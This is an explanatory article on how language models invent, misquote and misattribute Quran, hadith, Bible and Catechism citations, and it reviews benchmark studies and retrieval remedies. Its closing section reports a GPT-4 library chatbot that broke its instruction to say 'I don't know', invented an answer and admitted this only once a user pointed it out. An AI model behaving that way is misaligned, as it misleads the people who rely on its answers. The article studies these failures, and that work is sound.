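# Invented and misquoted scripture, hadith and catechism citations in language model answers

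## What a scriptural citation contains and how language models get it wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use LLMs, as do a growing number of apps for a single faith. People ask them what the Quran teaches about divorce, which psalm suits a funeral, or what the Catholic Church holds about purgatory. The answers often include quotations and references. Many of these are accurate, but others have a wrong word or verse number, and occasionally a chatbot produces a verse that no scripture contains.

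Researchers call all of this "hallucination", meaning output that sounds plausible but is false. The term is too broad for scripture, because a citation has four parts that a reader can check separately: the wording, the reference, the edition and the claim that rests on the verse. For example, an answer about God's love might quote "For God so loved the world" and cite John 3:16 in the New International Version (NIV). The edition matters because translations differ. The NIV has "one and only Son" where the King James Version (KJV) has "only begotten Son", so nobody can call either phrase a mistake without knowing which Bible the answer is quoting.

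### Four kinds of error

A *fabrication* is a quotation or reference that matches nothing in the source it names. In *AI Hallucinations, Chatbots, and the Truth of Holy Scripture*, Hodes (2023) describes asking an early version of the model behind ChatGPT for Bible quotations about truth. It returned a "John 5:5" beginning "We know that we shall behold a Mocker of Defamers". The real John 5:5 introduces a man who had been an invalid for thirty-eight years. Because the reference exists, a check that only looked for a valid book, chapter and verse would have missed the fabrication. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models, particularly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers.

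A *misquotation* is a real passage with altered, missing or added words or marks. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) reports several errors of this and other kinds. Three chatbots each wrote 50 essays on titles taken from Islamic scholars' blogs. A program built on OpenAI's o3 model checked the essays, and one human evaluator reviewed its output. One essay put advice about praying when "faced with decisions in life" in quotation marks. The checker traced it to a report in Sahih al-Bukhari, a revered collection of reports about the Prophet Muhammad, but that report makes the same general point in quite different words.

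A *misattribution* assigns real wording to the wrong verse, book, speaker, collection or number. Another essay cited "There is no compulsion in religion" as Quran 2:62, but the line comes from 2:256. The same essay cited "To you your religion, to me mine" as 29:46. The checker logged this as a misquotation because it looked up 29:46 and did not find the phrase there. But the phrase is a fair rendering of 109:6, so this is also a misattribution. To tell misattributions from misquotations, a checker has to search the whole book, not just the cited verse.

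The term for the fourth kind, the *misgrounded citation*, comes from law. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports a test, published that May, of commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions. The researchers separated incorrect answers from answers that described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support them. They thought the second kind of error might be more pernicious than an invented case. (In their 2024 versions, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than 34% of the time.) For religious citations, it makes sense to widen the term to any real, correctly identified source that fails to support the claim attached to it, whether or not the claim is true. Mushtaq and colleagues found a clear case in an essay by Fanar, a Qatari Arabic-language model, which cited Quran 2:282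 for the equal standing of men's and women's testimony. The verse concerns witnesses to a debt, but it specifies two men, or one man and two women.

Language models also leave out parts of a citation. An attribution such as "The Prophet said", with no collection or number, may be true but gives the reader no reference to check. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports such omissions considerably more often than outright fabrication.

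### What "correct" means for each text

Anyone checking a quotation needs a *canonical text*, the edition a community accepts as the standard wording. The Quran comes closest to having a single one. Its Arabic wording is standardised, and most printed copies divide it into 6,236 verses, or *ayahs*, though other traditional counts divide the same words slightly differently. A reader can therefore spot some false references from the verse number alone. For example, the second chapter has 286 verses, so "Quran 2:290" cannot be right.

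Arabic scripture is difficult to quote accurately because of its *diacritics*, the marks above and below the letters that supply the short vowels Arabic script normally leaves out. Changing one vowel in Quran 9:3 turns "God is free of the idolaters, and so is His Messenger" into "God is free of the idolaters and of His Messenger". *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) traces most of the model errors it analyses to confusion between words with different diacritics, or between similar phrases.

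Test designers have to choose how strictly to mark quotations. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) had experts in Islamic studies mark a Quran quotation as wrong if it contained a single wrong word or diacritic, but not if diacritics were missing. Incomplete verses also counted as wrong, which is severe, since preachers often quote half-verses. The best model quoted 84% of its verses correctly, but that figure covers only wording, because verse numbers were not scored.

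The Quran has no canonical English text, only translations. *Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) tests whether AI models notice a wrong reference under an English Quran quotation. Its quotations come from the Sahih International translation, which puts the translators' additions in square brackets. An early draft of the test deleted the bracketed words along with the brackets, so the researchers misquoted their source until an audit caught the error.

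A *hadith*, a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved, has more parts to get wrong. It consists of an *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on, and a *matn*, the text of the report. A citation normally names the collection and a number within it, and the number depends on the edition. For one of their tasks, Mubarak and colleagues used an abridged Sahih al-Bukhari with 2,254 reports. The full work has more than 7,000, counting repeats, so the same number will usually lead to different reports in the two books.

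Scholars also grade hadiths from sound to forged, and knowing a hadith's exact wording does not reveal its grade. *Fabricating Holiness* (2025) describes a dataset that includes some 2,400 fabricated hadiths gathered from Islamic websites. A model could quote all of them exactly and still mislead its reader about the Prophet. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, therefore includes questions about which collection a report belongs to and whether the report is good, weak or not a hadith at all.

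Bibles differ in both wording and numbering. *Large language model for Bible sentiment analysis* (2024) compares five English versions of the Sermon on the Mount, and where one has "you hypocrite" another has "you false one". The psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd" is number 23 in most modern Bibles but number 22 in the Vulgate, the Latin Bible, which joins two earlier psalms into one. *PrOnto* (2023) notes that the ERV, a loose English translation, merges Acts 1:16 and 1:17 into a single verse without marking where the first ends. An answer can therefore be right by one Bible and wrong by another, so a fair test has to name its edition in the question.

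The Catechism of the Catholic Church, the official summary of Catholic teaching, has 2,865 numbered paragraphs, and people cite it by paragraph number. The text under a number can change. In 2018 Pope Francis revised paragraph 2267 to call the death penalty inadmissible. The earlier text had allowed it in rare cases. A model that gives the old text for paragraph 2267 misreports what the Church now teaches, even though it accurately quotes a real edition.

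### Why recall from training goes wrong

An LLM working without outside tools cannot look up a Bible verse. Training leaves it with a large set of numerical weights, which it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model generates scripture the same way as any other text, and no step compares the quotation with the source.

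Language models recite famous verses very well because the training text contains them many times in the same form, so nearly all of the probability falls on the right token at each step. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied memorisation in Pythia, a family of small open models whose training text is public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of the memorised text had at least six copies in the training data, and the natural-language part of this repeated text was largely website boilerplate, liturgy and software licences. Bible quotations were one of their standard examples.

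Even a small chance of error at each token adds up over a verse. Suppose a verse has 25 tokens and the software draws each one at random according to the model's probabilities. If the right token has a probability of 99.9% at every step, the whole verse comes out correct about 97.5% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 60%.

For a rarer verse with several translations, the probabilities are spread across more possible words. In Obadiah 16, for example, the NIV has people drinking on "my holy hill", and the KJV has "my holy mountain". Both phrases appear in the model's training data, and whichever word the software picks after "my holy" influences what comes next. The two versions differ again later in the verse. Including "NIV translation" in the question makes the NIV wording more likely, but perhaps not by enough at every point where the versions differ, so the result can start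 in one Bible and finish in another. Setting the software always to take the most probable token removes the randomness but doesn't prevent this mixing, since the most probable word may at some point belong to the wrong translation. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) summarises a test run with that setting, in which smaller models often mixed up translations while the largest recalled all the passages well.

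That last result suggests that blending depends partly on model size. Rare passages made up 4.49% of what the smallest Pythia model had memorised and 11.34% of what the largest had. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that for liturgical text the models were storing slight differences between translations. This is only a conjecture, and even the largest Pythia model is tiny by current standards. But *ParaPO* (2025) summarises other research that supports it, which found that larger models memorise more and that models memorise frequent text more readily.

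References are harder than words, because nothing about a verse hints at its number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this precise. They imagine an "Is-It-Valid" test, in which a model must sort a half-and-half mix of true statements and random plausible errors, and they prove that the rate at which a freshly trained model generates errors obeys

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

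Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model would sort wrongly, and $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after this first stage of training. The paper's running example is birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. Apart from a few repeated verses, a Quran quotation has one right reference and 6,235 wrong ones, so the ratio is close to zero. If a model cannot tell right references from wrong ones, it will mostly write wrong ones.

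It is less clear how much of this theory applies to scripture. The theory implies that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in training. Hardly any Bible or Quran verse appears only once on the internet, but an obscure hadith with its number might, as might a catechism paragraph in a less common language. The theory therefore predicts errors in citing rarely reproduced texts but does not rule out accurate recall of widely reproduced ones.

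The results of Abtahi and colleagues fit that reading. They showed models 2,400 images, pairing each of 100 English Quran verses with its true reference and three false ones in six visual designs. OpenAI's older GPT-4o accepted 17.67% of false references to a nearby verse and 24.17% of those to a verse in another chapter with similar vocabulary, but only 2.83% of those to a distant verse in the same chapter. It mostly went wrong where the true and false verses had something in common. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 false pairings. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accepted between 52% and 99%, and one of them, MiniCPM-V 4.5, never abstained. So a strong model can match well-known verses to their numbers from memory. It may still write the wrong number itself, because recognising a valid answer is generally easier than generating one, as in the inequality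 above.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, not from next-token prediction in particular, and that any method that does this fitting will make them. They attribute the persistence of confident guessing to how developers grade models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of a verse number raises its expected score by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

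These points largely explain the invented John 5:5. Hodes had asked for a list of quotations with references, which fixed the form of the answer. Once the model had begun an item in the list, the probable next tokens were ones that sounded like scripture, followed by a book name, a number, a colon and another number. Each step was a reasonable continuation of the text before it, so the model was unlikely to decline to finish the item.

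### Looking the text up

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a text collection and gives them to the model before it answers, so the model can copy a verse rather than generate it from its training. The software typically converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with similar lists for every stored passage, and takes the closest matches. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Islamic chatbots as often built this way. Stanford HAI lists searches that missed the right document and searches that found a similar but inapplicable one. In a religious collection, a search could similarly return a weak hadith that closely resembles a sound one. The model may also alter a passage as it copies.

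In *agentic retrieval* the model chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again if it needs to. The o3-based checker of Mushtaq and colleagues, which worked this way, looked up Quran 2:282 and found that the verse did not support Fanar's claim about testimony. It then noticed that the link in the essay led to a different verse, 65:2, and fetched that one too in case the link was misplaced. A single fixed search would have stopped at 2:282. Looking up a text settles its wording, but the model still has to interpret it. The checker dismissed 65:2 as a verse about divorce with no bearing on testimony, which is a bit harsh, since the verse also tells the parties to call two just witnesses.

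A *connector* lets an assistant call an outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The service publishes a list of its functions, such as one that takes a book, chapter, verse and translation. The model writes a request in that format, the assistant's software sends it, and the service returns the text from its own database. If the model doesn't call the connector, its quotation may still be wrong. The YouVersion app in ChatGPT is a scripture service of this general kind.

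### Faith-specific or general, retrieving or recalling

Whether a system looks texts up is a separate question from whether its makers built it for one religious tradition, though the two are easy to confuse. A system can have both features, either one alone, or neither.

| | Retrieves the text | Recalls the text |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-specific | Ansari AI, an Islamic chatbot that runs on GPT-4o or Claude and searches the Quran and hadith | QuranGPT, if "trained on religious texts" is the whole story |
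| General | OpenAI's o3 with a Quran lookup tool, as Mushtaq and colleagues used it | GPT-5.5 judging Quran references from an image, as Abtahi and colleagues tested it |

The entries describe set-ups more than products. Take the lookup tool away from o3 and it moves one cell to the right.

It is unclear whether QuranGPT searches religious texts when it answers. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* describes it, along with Bible.Ai, Gita GPT, Buddhabot and Apostle Paul AI, as "trained on religious texts", but does not mention whether any of them retrieves passages from those texts. The phrase may be journalistic shorthand for a retrieval system. If it is literal, the extra training may not help much with quotation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which models learned new facts slowly from this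 kind of additional training and afterwards hallucinated more about facts they had already learned. A name like QuranGPT is not evidence of retrieval, so a user would need the developer's documentation or an answer that displays the passage the app fetched.

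## Six Arabic-capable models quoting the Quran and hadith, checked by experts

Mubarak and colleagues tested six Arabic-capable systems while preparing the data for IslamicEval 2025, a contest in detecting and correcting scripture errors in chatbot answers. Experts checked the wording of the verses and hadiths in the systems' answers. Two of the systems ran on the same model, but only one looked texts up, so comparing them gives an approximate measure of how retrieval affects quotation.

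### How the experts marked the answers

The 251 questions came from an earlier dataset, Qur'an QA 2023, and cover Islamic law, interpretation of the Quran and general teachings. One asks for the evidence that prophets and messengers do not know the unseen. Each system received every question once, with a short Arabic instruction to answer it "citing evidence from the Qur'an and Prophetic Hadiths". This produced 1,501 answers instead of 1,506 because the retrieval system failed on five questions.

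The instruction probably affected the results. It calls for evidence from both sources even if the model has memorised nothing suitable, and it doesn't mention that the model can leave a quotation out. Someone who simply asks a question might get fewer quotations, and perhaps a smaller share of wrong ones.

Three linguists from Egypt with expertise in Arabic and Islamic studies checked the answers. They highlighted each passage presented as a verse or hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect. For an incorrect passage, they tried to identify the original text and pasted in the correct wording, using a King Saud University website for the Quran and the Dorar website for hadith. If they could not find a plausible original, they wrote "Wrong".

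For hadiths as well as verses, one wrong word or diacritic, or an omission, made a quotation incorrect. Missing diacritics did not count as errors, so a model that left them out had fewer chances to go wrong than one that tried to supply every vowel. The experts also highlighted neighbouring verses as a single passage, so the "verses" in the results are probably passages, some of them several verses long. An error anywhere in a passage made all of it incorrect.

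Nobody scored verse numbers, hadith numbers or narrators' names, so a perfect quotation with the wrong reference still got full credit. Nobody judged whether a quotation was relevant to the question, either. In the previous section's terms, the marking could detect fabricated wording and misquotations but not misattributions or misgrounded citations.

### The results

| System | Correct verses, out of those quoted | Correct hadiths, out of those quoted | Average words per answer |
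|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | 84.06% of 1,104 | 59.33% of 654 | 297 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b with retrieval | 82.01% of 1,634 | 63.17% of 467 | 742 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b | 65.33% of 548 | 38.17% of 372 | 153 |
| Jais-13B-Chat | 41.72% of 151 | 26.51% of 83 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.86% of 379 | 1.82% of 55 | 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.77% of 797 | 0.53% of 564 | 230 |

The number before the "B" in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights. All six models are small by current standards.

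Multiplying out the percentages gives 6,808 quotations, of which the experts accepted 3,604, or 53%. The models varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got 38 of its 797 verses and 3 of its 564 hadiths right. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got 1 of its 55 hadiths right. Because it attempted so few, its answers contained about a tenth as many false hadiths as Llama's.

The percentages count fabrications and misquotations together, but the contest gives a rough idea of the split. In one part, entrants had to supply the true text for each incorrect quotation or report that none existed. Reporting "none" every time would have scored 67.52%, so the experts had found no original for about two-thirds of the errors. The rest were presumably misquotations of real passages. This estimate is based on only 104 answers, which may not be representative. In another batch of 104 answers from the same contest,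 70% of the quotations were correct, compared with 53% overall.

### Error rate and error count

The matched pair came from the team behind Fanar, the Qatari model mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, on their own material, then ran it once from memory and once with retrieval. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | From memory | With retrieval |
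|---|---|---|
| Verses quoted | 548 | 1,634 |
| Verses correct | 358 | 1,340 |
| Verses wrong | 190 | 294 |
| Hadiths quoted | 372 | 467 |
| Hadiths correct | 142 | 295 |
| Hadiths wrong | 230 | 172 |

Retrieval cut the error rate on verses from 34.67% to 17.99%. But the system with retrieval wrote answers almost five times as long and quoted three times as many verses, so the number of wrong verses rose by more than a hundred. On hadith, the error rate fell from 61.83% to 36.83%, and the number of wrong quotations fell too.

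The two results differ because the number of wrong quotations $W$ is the number of quotations $N$ multiplied by the error rate $e$:

$$\frac{W_{\text{retrieval}}}{W_{\text{memory}}} = \frac{N_{\text{retrieval}}}{N_{\text{memory}}} \times \frac{e_{\text{retrieval}}}{e_{\text{memory}}}$$

With retrieval, the Gemma system quoted 2.98 times as many verses at 0.52 times the error rate, so the number of wrong verses rose by about 55% (2.98 × 0.52 ≈ 1.55). It quoted 1.26 times as many hadith at 0.60 times the error rate, so the number of wrong hadith fell by about 25% (1.26 × 0.60 ≈ 0.75). At the lower error rate for verses, the system could have quoted up to 1.93 times as many before the number of wrong ones grew.

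Counting verses and hadiths together, answers from memory contained an average of 2.0 correct quotations and 1.7 wrong ones, while answers with retrieval contained 6.6 correct and 1.9 wrong. Retrieval is much better for a preacher who picks one quotation for a sermon, since the chance of picking a wrong one falls from 46% to 22%. But an editor who has to find and fix every error before publishing the answer has slightly more errors to fix, in a much longer text.

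Error counts alone are a poor way to rank the systems, because a system that quotes less has fewer chances to misquote. Jais-13B-Chat had the fewest wrong quotations of the six, 149, but only because its answers averaged 46 words and contained few quotations.

Retrieval does not have to increase the number of errors. If the Gemma system had quoted 548 verses at the error rate it had with retrieval, about 99 would have been wrong instead of 190. A developer could try to achieve this by limiting the length of answers or the number of quotations, although the limit might change the error rate.

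It is less clear why a system that retrieved passages before answering still got 18% of its verses wrong. Mubarak and colleagues do not describe the collection it searched or say which of the wrong verses were among the passages it retrieved. The search may have missed the right verse, or the model may have added others from memory, since a 742-word answer is long enough to include them. It may also have copied half a verse correctly, which the marking rules counted as an error. These explanations call for different remedies. If most of the errors were half-verses, the quotations were much less misleading than the percentage suggests.

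The five unanswered questions are a smaller problem for the comparison. If they were unusually hard, leaving them out makes the retrieval system look slightly better than it is, but they are only 2% of the set.

### What Arabic training contributes

ALLaM-7B, developed by the Saudi government's Data and AI Authority and trained with a focus on Arabic, had the highest score on verses. It got 84.06% of its verses right without retrieval, compared with 82.01% for Gemma with retrieval. On hadith, Gemma with retrieval scored higher, at 63.17% to ALLaM's 59.33%. If each quotation counts as an independent trial, chance could easily produce either gap, so the two systems performed about equally well.

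This challenges the idea that only retrieval can protect the wording of scripture. But the Quran is unusually easy for models to recall, because its Arabic text appears all over the internet in one standard form.

Arabic training does not guarantee accurate recall. Fewer than half of the verses quoted by Jais-13B-Chat, an Arabic-English model developed in the United Arab Emirates, were correct, although it is nearly twice the size of ALLaM. It is also an older model. *Jais 2* (2026), which introduces its successor, dates the original to 2023. The very short answers may also have lowered its score, if they led it to quote parts of verses.

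Every model specially trained in Arabic did far better than the two general multilingual models, Qwen and Llama. Size cannot explain this, since ALLaM is the smallest of the six. The most likely reason is that the Arabic-focused developers trained on more Arabic religious text, but the table cannot confirm this because the models also have different makers, release dates and training methods. The researchers also did not test Gemma without the Fanar team's fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of its 65.33% came from it.

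The results are even less informative about faith-specific systems, because specialising in Arabic is not the same as specialising in Islam. Mubarak and colleagues chose the six models to balance Arabic-focused and multilingual ones, and they do not present any of them as an assistant built for Islam.

A later test suggests that ALLaM's accuracy with the text of verses does not extend to their numbers. *IslamicMMLU* includes a task in which the model gets a chapter and verse number and has to choose the matching text. The wrong options include a similarly worded verse from elsewhere and a verse two places away in the same chapter. A fourth option is that no such verse exists. ALLaM-7B chose correctly 31.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

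The two tests are not perfectly comparable. *IslamicMMLU* deliberately uses verses that resemble other verses, whereas in IslamicEval ALLaM could quote whatever its training had made most probable, which would often be a famous verse. The ALLaM releases may also differ. But the gap between 84% and 31% fits the previous section's argument that a verse's wording is easier to memorise than its number, so readers could probably rely on fewer of ALLaM's full citations than its wording score suggests.

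On the same task, Jais-2-70B, a much larger successor to the Jais model in IslamicEval, scored 41.8%. The general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.9% and 99.1%. So the advantage of Arabic-focused models over small multilingual ones does not extend to the leading general models, at least for recognising a verse among four options.

### Why hadith scored lower than the Quran

All six systems did worse on hadith than on verses. The gap was 25 percentage points for ALLaM, 27 for Gemma from memory, 19 for Gemma with retrieval and 15 for Jais. It was only 4 or 5 points for Llama and Qwen, but they quoted almost no verses correctly.

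Mubarak and colleagues attribute the gap to the size and structure of the sources. The hadith literature is far larger and more variable than the Quran, even counting only the six collections that Sunni Muslims regard as most reliable. A typical hadith therefore appears less often in training data than a typical verse, and in more versions. Sahih al-Bukhari alone gives the famous report that actions depend on intentions in several slightly different wordings, some with "intentions" and some with "intention". A model that has learned all of them can produce a mixture that appears in no collection, much as it can blend two English Bibles.

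Length probably matters too. Some hadiths are a single sentence, but many tell a story that runs to a paragraph, and the experts accepted only complete and exact quotations. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time would reproduce a 25-token verse correctly 78% of the time, but a 100-token hadith only 37% of the time. So a model that recalled both texts equally well per token would still score lower on hadith.

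Part of the gap may also come from how the experts marked the answers. They checked hadiths against the six main Sunni collections, so they may have marked a genuine report as wrong if it appears only in another book, such as the *Musnad* of Ahmad ibn Hanbal. However, the Dorar website, which they used for corrections, covers books beyond the six. Quran quotations don't have this problem because there is only one book to check.

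Retrieval narrowed the gap between hadiths and verses but did not close it, which suggests that poor memory is not the whole explanation. Hadiths may be harder to find because the collection is large and has many near-duplicates, and a long hadith gives the model more opportunities to cut or alter the text as it copies.

The models may know more about what hadiths contain than their low scores suggest. On the multiple-choice questions of *IslamicMMLU*, ALLaM-7B scored 70.9% on hadith and 43.2% on the Quran, whereas in IslamicEval it did better on the Quran. Many of the hadith questions in *IslamicMMLU* ask for a missing word or the chapter a report belongs to, which a model can often work out from the general sense. Reproducing a whole report exactly is much harder. IslamicEval did not score how reliable scholars consider a hadith or whether the answer gave a reference for it.

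### How far the results apply to current systems

The Fanar team's comparison is useful because the model stayed the same, but the table as a whole covers a narrow group of systems. None has more than 13 billion parameters, all date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a frontier assistant (a leading commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). The questions and answers were entirely in Arabic, so the results are not direct evidence about English translations of the Quran, or about answers in Urdu, Turkish or Malay.

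The marks are also somewhat uncertain, because a single annotator marked each answer. The organisers then reviewed the 462 answers in their development and test sets several times, but promised a revised version of the other 1,044 later. The published percentages cover both groups, so they may shift a little. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin point out in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* that the test set labels are not public, so outsiders cannot easily recheck the percentages. Marking errors could change the order of ALLaM and the retrieval system, but they could hardly explain the gap between ALLaM and Llama.

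There seems to be no published rerun of the 251 questions on current frontier models. The closest substitute, *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, 2026), measured how often models generate Quran verses that match the true text exactly. Most small open models did so less than 1% of the time, which makes the Llama and Qwen results less likely to be an accident of one test. The best commercial model reached 69%. That score isn't directly comparable with ALLaM's 84%, because exact matching may be a stricter standard than the experts applied, and the two tests asked for verses in different ways. But it suggests that even strong commercial models still made frequent errors when writing verses from memory in late 2025, when the researchers presented the work. Smaller models passed 95% accuracy when they had a tool for looking verses up in a database,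 though the researchers call this result preliminary.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Islamic law rather than quotation, also found a wide gap between Llama-3.1-8B and stronger models. Llama gave fabricated or inaccurate legal content in more than 55% of its answers, compared with 19.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A frontier assistant would therefore probably have done much better than Llama in IslamicEval, though it might still have made errors.

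A higher version number doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Abtahi and colleagues' image test of English Quran references, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 4.72% of the false references, while GPT-5.5 accepted none.

*When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes IslamicEval 2026, the second IslamicEval contest, which is now under way. It divides each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, its chain of transmission and the source that the answer claims for it. A separate task is to judge whether the citation is relevant to the question. These changes would cover two of the largest omissions in the 2025 marking, false attributions and irrelevant quotations. The organisers limit the software that checks the answers to models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, but the models that wrote the answers may be larger.

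Magdy's *Call for Participation* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for entries and says the organisers plan to hold the event at the ArabicNLP conference in Budapest. The *Call for Participation* for ImageEval 2026, another contest at the same conference, gives the dates as 24–29 October. No results appear to have been published as of early October 2026.

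## Hadith reports cited without a traceable source

IslamicEval gave a correctly worded hadith full marks even if it came with no reference. A reader needs the collection, the number, the chain of transmitters (isnad) and the grade to check a report before repeating it. Hadith scholars grade a report by asking whether each transmitter was trustworthy, had a good memory and could have heard the report from the previous one. Scholars sometimes disagree, so a careful writer names the scholar who gave the grade.

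*Grading the Narrators* (2026), which proposes judging claims in AI systems the way hadith scholars judge reports, explains that independent chains of transmission can raise a report's grade. It also notes that Western historians such as Joseph Schacht have questioned the traditional methods. A grade of "sound" is therefore a rating by Muslim scholars, and historians may still dispute whether Muhammad said what is reported.

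### One report, from a full citation to "the Prophet said"

"Actions are judged by intentions" is the first report in Sahih al-Bukhari. According to its chain of transmission, Umar ibn al-Khattab, later the second caliph, heard it from the Prophet and told Alqama ibn Waqqas. Alqama told Muhammad ibn Ibrahim al-Taymi, who told Yahya ibn Sa'id al-Ansari, who told Sufyan ibn Uyayna, who told al-Humaydi, one of Bukhari's teachers. The report is also number 1907 in the usual numbering of Sahih Muslim, which Sunnis trust most alongside Bukhari's collection, and scholars grade it sound.

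The number saves the reader time and also identifies which version is being quoted. Bukhari's number 1 lacks a clause about people who emigrate for the sake of God and His Messenger, but his number 54, the same report from a different teacher, includes it. A quotation with the clause is therefore accurate if cited to number 54 and a misquotation if cited to number 1. The chain is also useful, because scholars hold that every sound version passes through the same four people, from Umar to Yahya. A specialist would be suspicious of one that starts with anybody else.

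Language models often give much less than this:

| Form of the citation | What the reader can still do |
|---|---|
| Umar ibn al-Khattab; Sahih al-Bukhari 1; Sahih Muslim 1907; sound | Open the page, read the chain and compare the wording |
| "Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim" | Search two books, knowing that Sunni scholars accept both |
| "Reported in Sahih al-Bukhari" | Search one book of more than 7,000 reports |
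| "A hadith states" | Search the whole hadith literature |
| "The Prophet said" | The same, with no assurance that any collection contains the report |

A missing reference matters little for a famous report, because anyone can paste the wording into a search engine. It is much harder to find an obscure report from a loose English paraphrase. The collection's name is also a better guide to a report's reliability for some books than for others. Sunan al-Tirmidhi, for example, contains both weak and sound reports, so "reported by al-Tirmidhi" doesn't establish the report's grade.

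### The Sydney-led study

The four shorter forms in the table all appear in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, which Muhammad Sajjad Akbar of the University of Sydney and four colleagues released in July 2026. They wrote ten sets of five open questions on the Quran, hadith, Islamic law and personal guidance. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put the questions to any assistant they liked, on any subscription. The researchers compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI, and based their conclusions on the five sets with complete responses.

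The researchers found missing hadith numbers "common", and citations that named only Sahih al-Bukhari or Sahih Muslim "frequent". Phrases such as "The Prophet said" and "Scholars have said", with no source, were also common, especially from ChatGPT and Copilot. Opinions credited to unnamed scholars and summaries that merged the views of different legal schools were common too. The researchers labelled possible invented citations "rare".

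One sample answer, about kindness, shows the typical fault. It quotes "Allah is Kind and loves kindness in all matters" and credits Bukhari and Muslim, then quotes a line about mercy and credits al-Tirmidhi. Both reports are real (Bukhari 6927 and Tirmidhi 1924), but the answer omits the hadith numbers, which would have let the reader check the quotations in a minute.

The researchers also scored the assistants from 1 to 5. Explanations of hadith averaged about 3.0, against 4.4 for interpretation of the Quran. Gemini scored highest for completeness of citation, with 3.8, followed by Claude with 3.2 and ChatGPT with 3.0. ChatGPT scored highest for fluency, with 4.7, so polished writing was a poor guide to whether an answer had usable references.

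These results are weaker evidence than the scores suggest. The paper uses labels instead of counts, so "common" could mean 30% of answers or 90%. It doesn't explain the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4. Participants chose their own assistants, so differences between Claude and Copilot may partly reflect differences between their users. The UK answers for one of the five question sets appear to be incomplete. Only five of the 25 questions ask directly for a hadith or for the Prophet's words, and these were an easy test because websites and sermons constantly cover their topics, which are intentions, kindness, charity, knowledge and anger.

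A more serious problem is that the researchers applied the "rare" label to references that looked authentic but lacked enough information to be traced. Such references are incomplete, which the researchers had already found to be common, but they aren't confirmed inventions. An unsourced "The Prophet said" could also introduce an invented report. To show that invention was rare, the researchers would have had to trace every unsourced report to a book, and the paper doesn't describe doing so. Its finding that assistants leave out numbers is probably right, since anyone can see a missing number, but its finding that they seldom invent reports is much less secure.

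### The library project in Palermo

*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes errors from Digital Maktaba, a project that uses AI to help catalogue Arabic-script books at the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo. The abstract lists "fabricated hadith reports" among the project's recurring errors. The article itself neither quotes one nor gives a count, so it is evidence that fabrication happened but not of how often.

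The article gives more detail about other failures. When the project team told ChatGPT that the collection was multilingual, it proposed subject headings such as "Sirah in Azerbaijani". *Sirah* is the biography of the Prophet, and Islamic libraries do not divide it by language. In a separate controlled test, a model had to assign a passage a subject from a fixed list. The passage mentioned Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the first four caliphs, and the model filed it under "Christians in dār al-Islām" (Christians in lands under Muslim rule). El Ganadi concludes that it had mistaken the caliphs for Christians. This seems likely, but the article doesn't reproduce the passage, and texts about early caliphs do sometimes concern their Christian subjects.

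The project also built a chatbot librarian, Amin al-Maktaba, by giving GPT-4 a curated collection of texts and a set of instructions, including one to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the information. The chatbot still speculated frequently, and in at least one case it invented an answer. It acknowledged breaking this instruction only after a user pointed it out.

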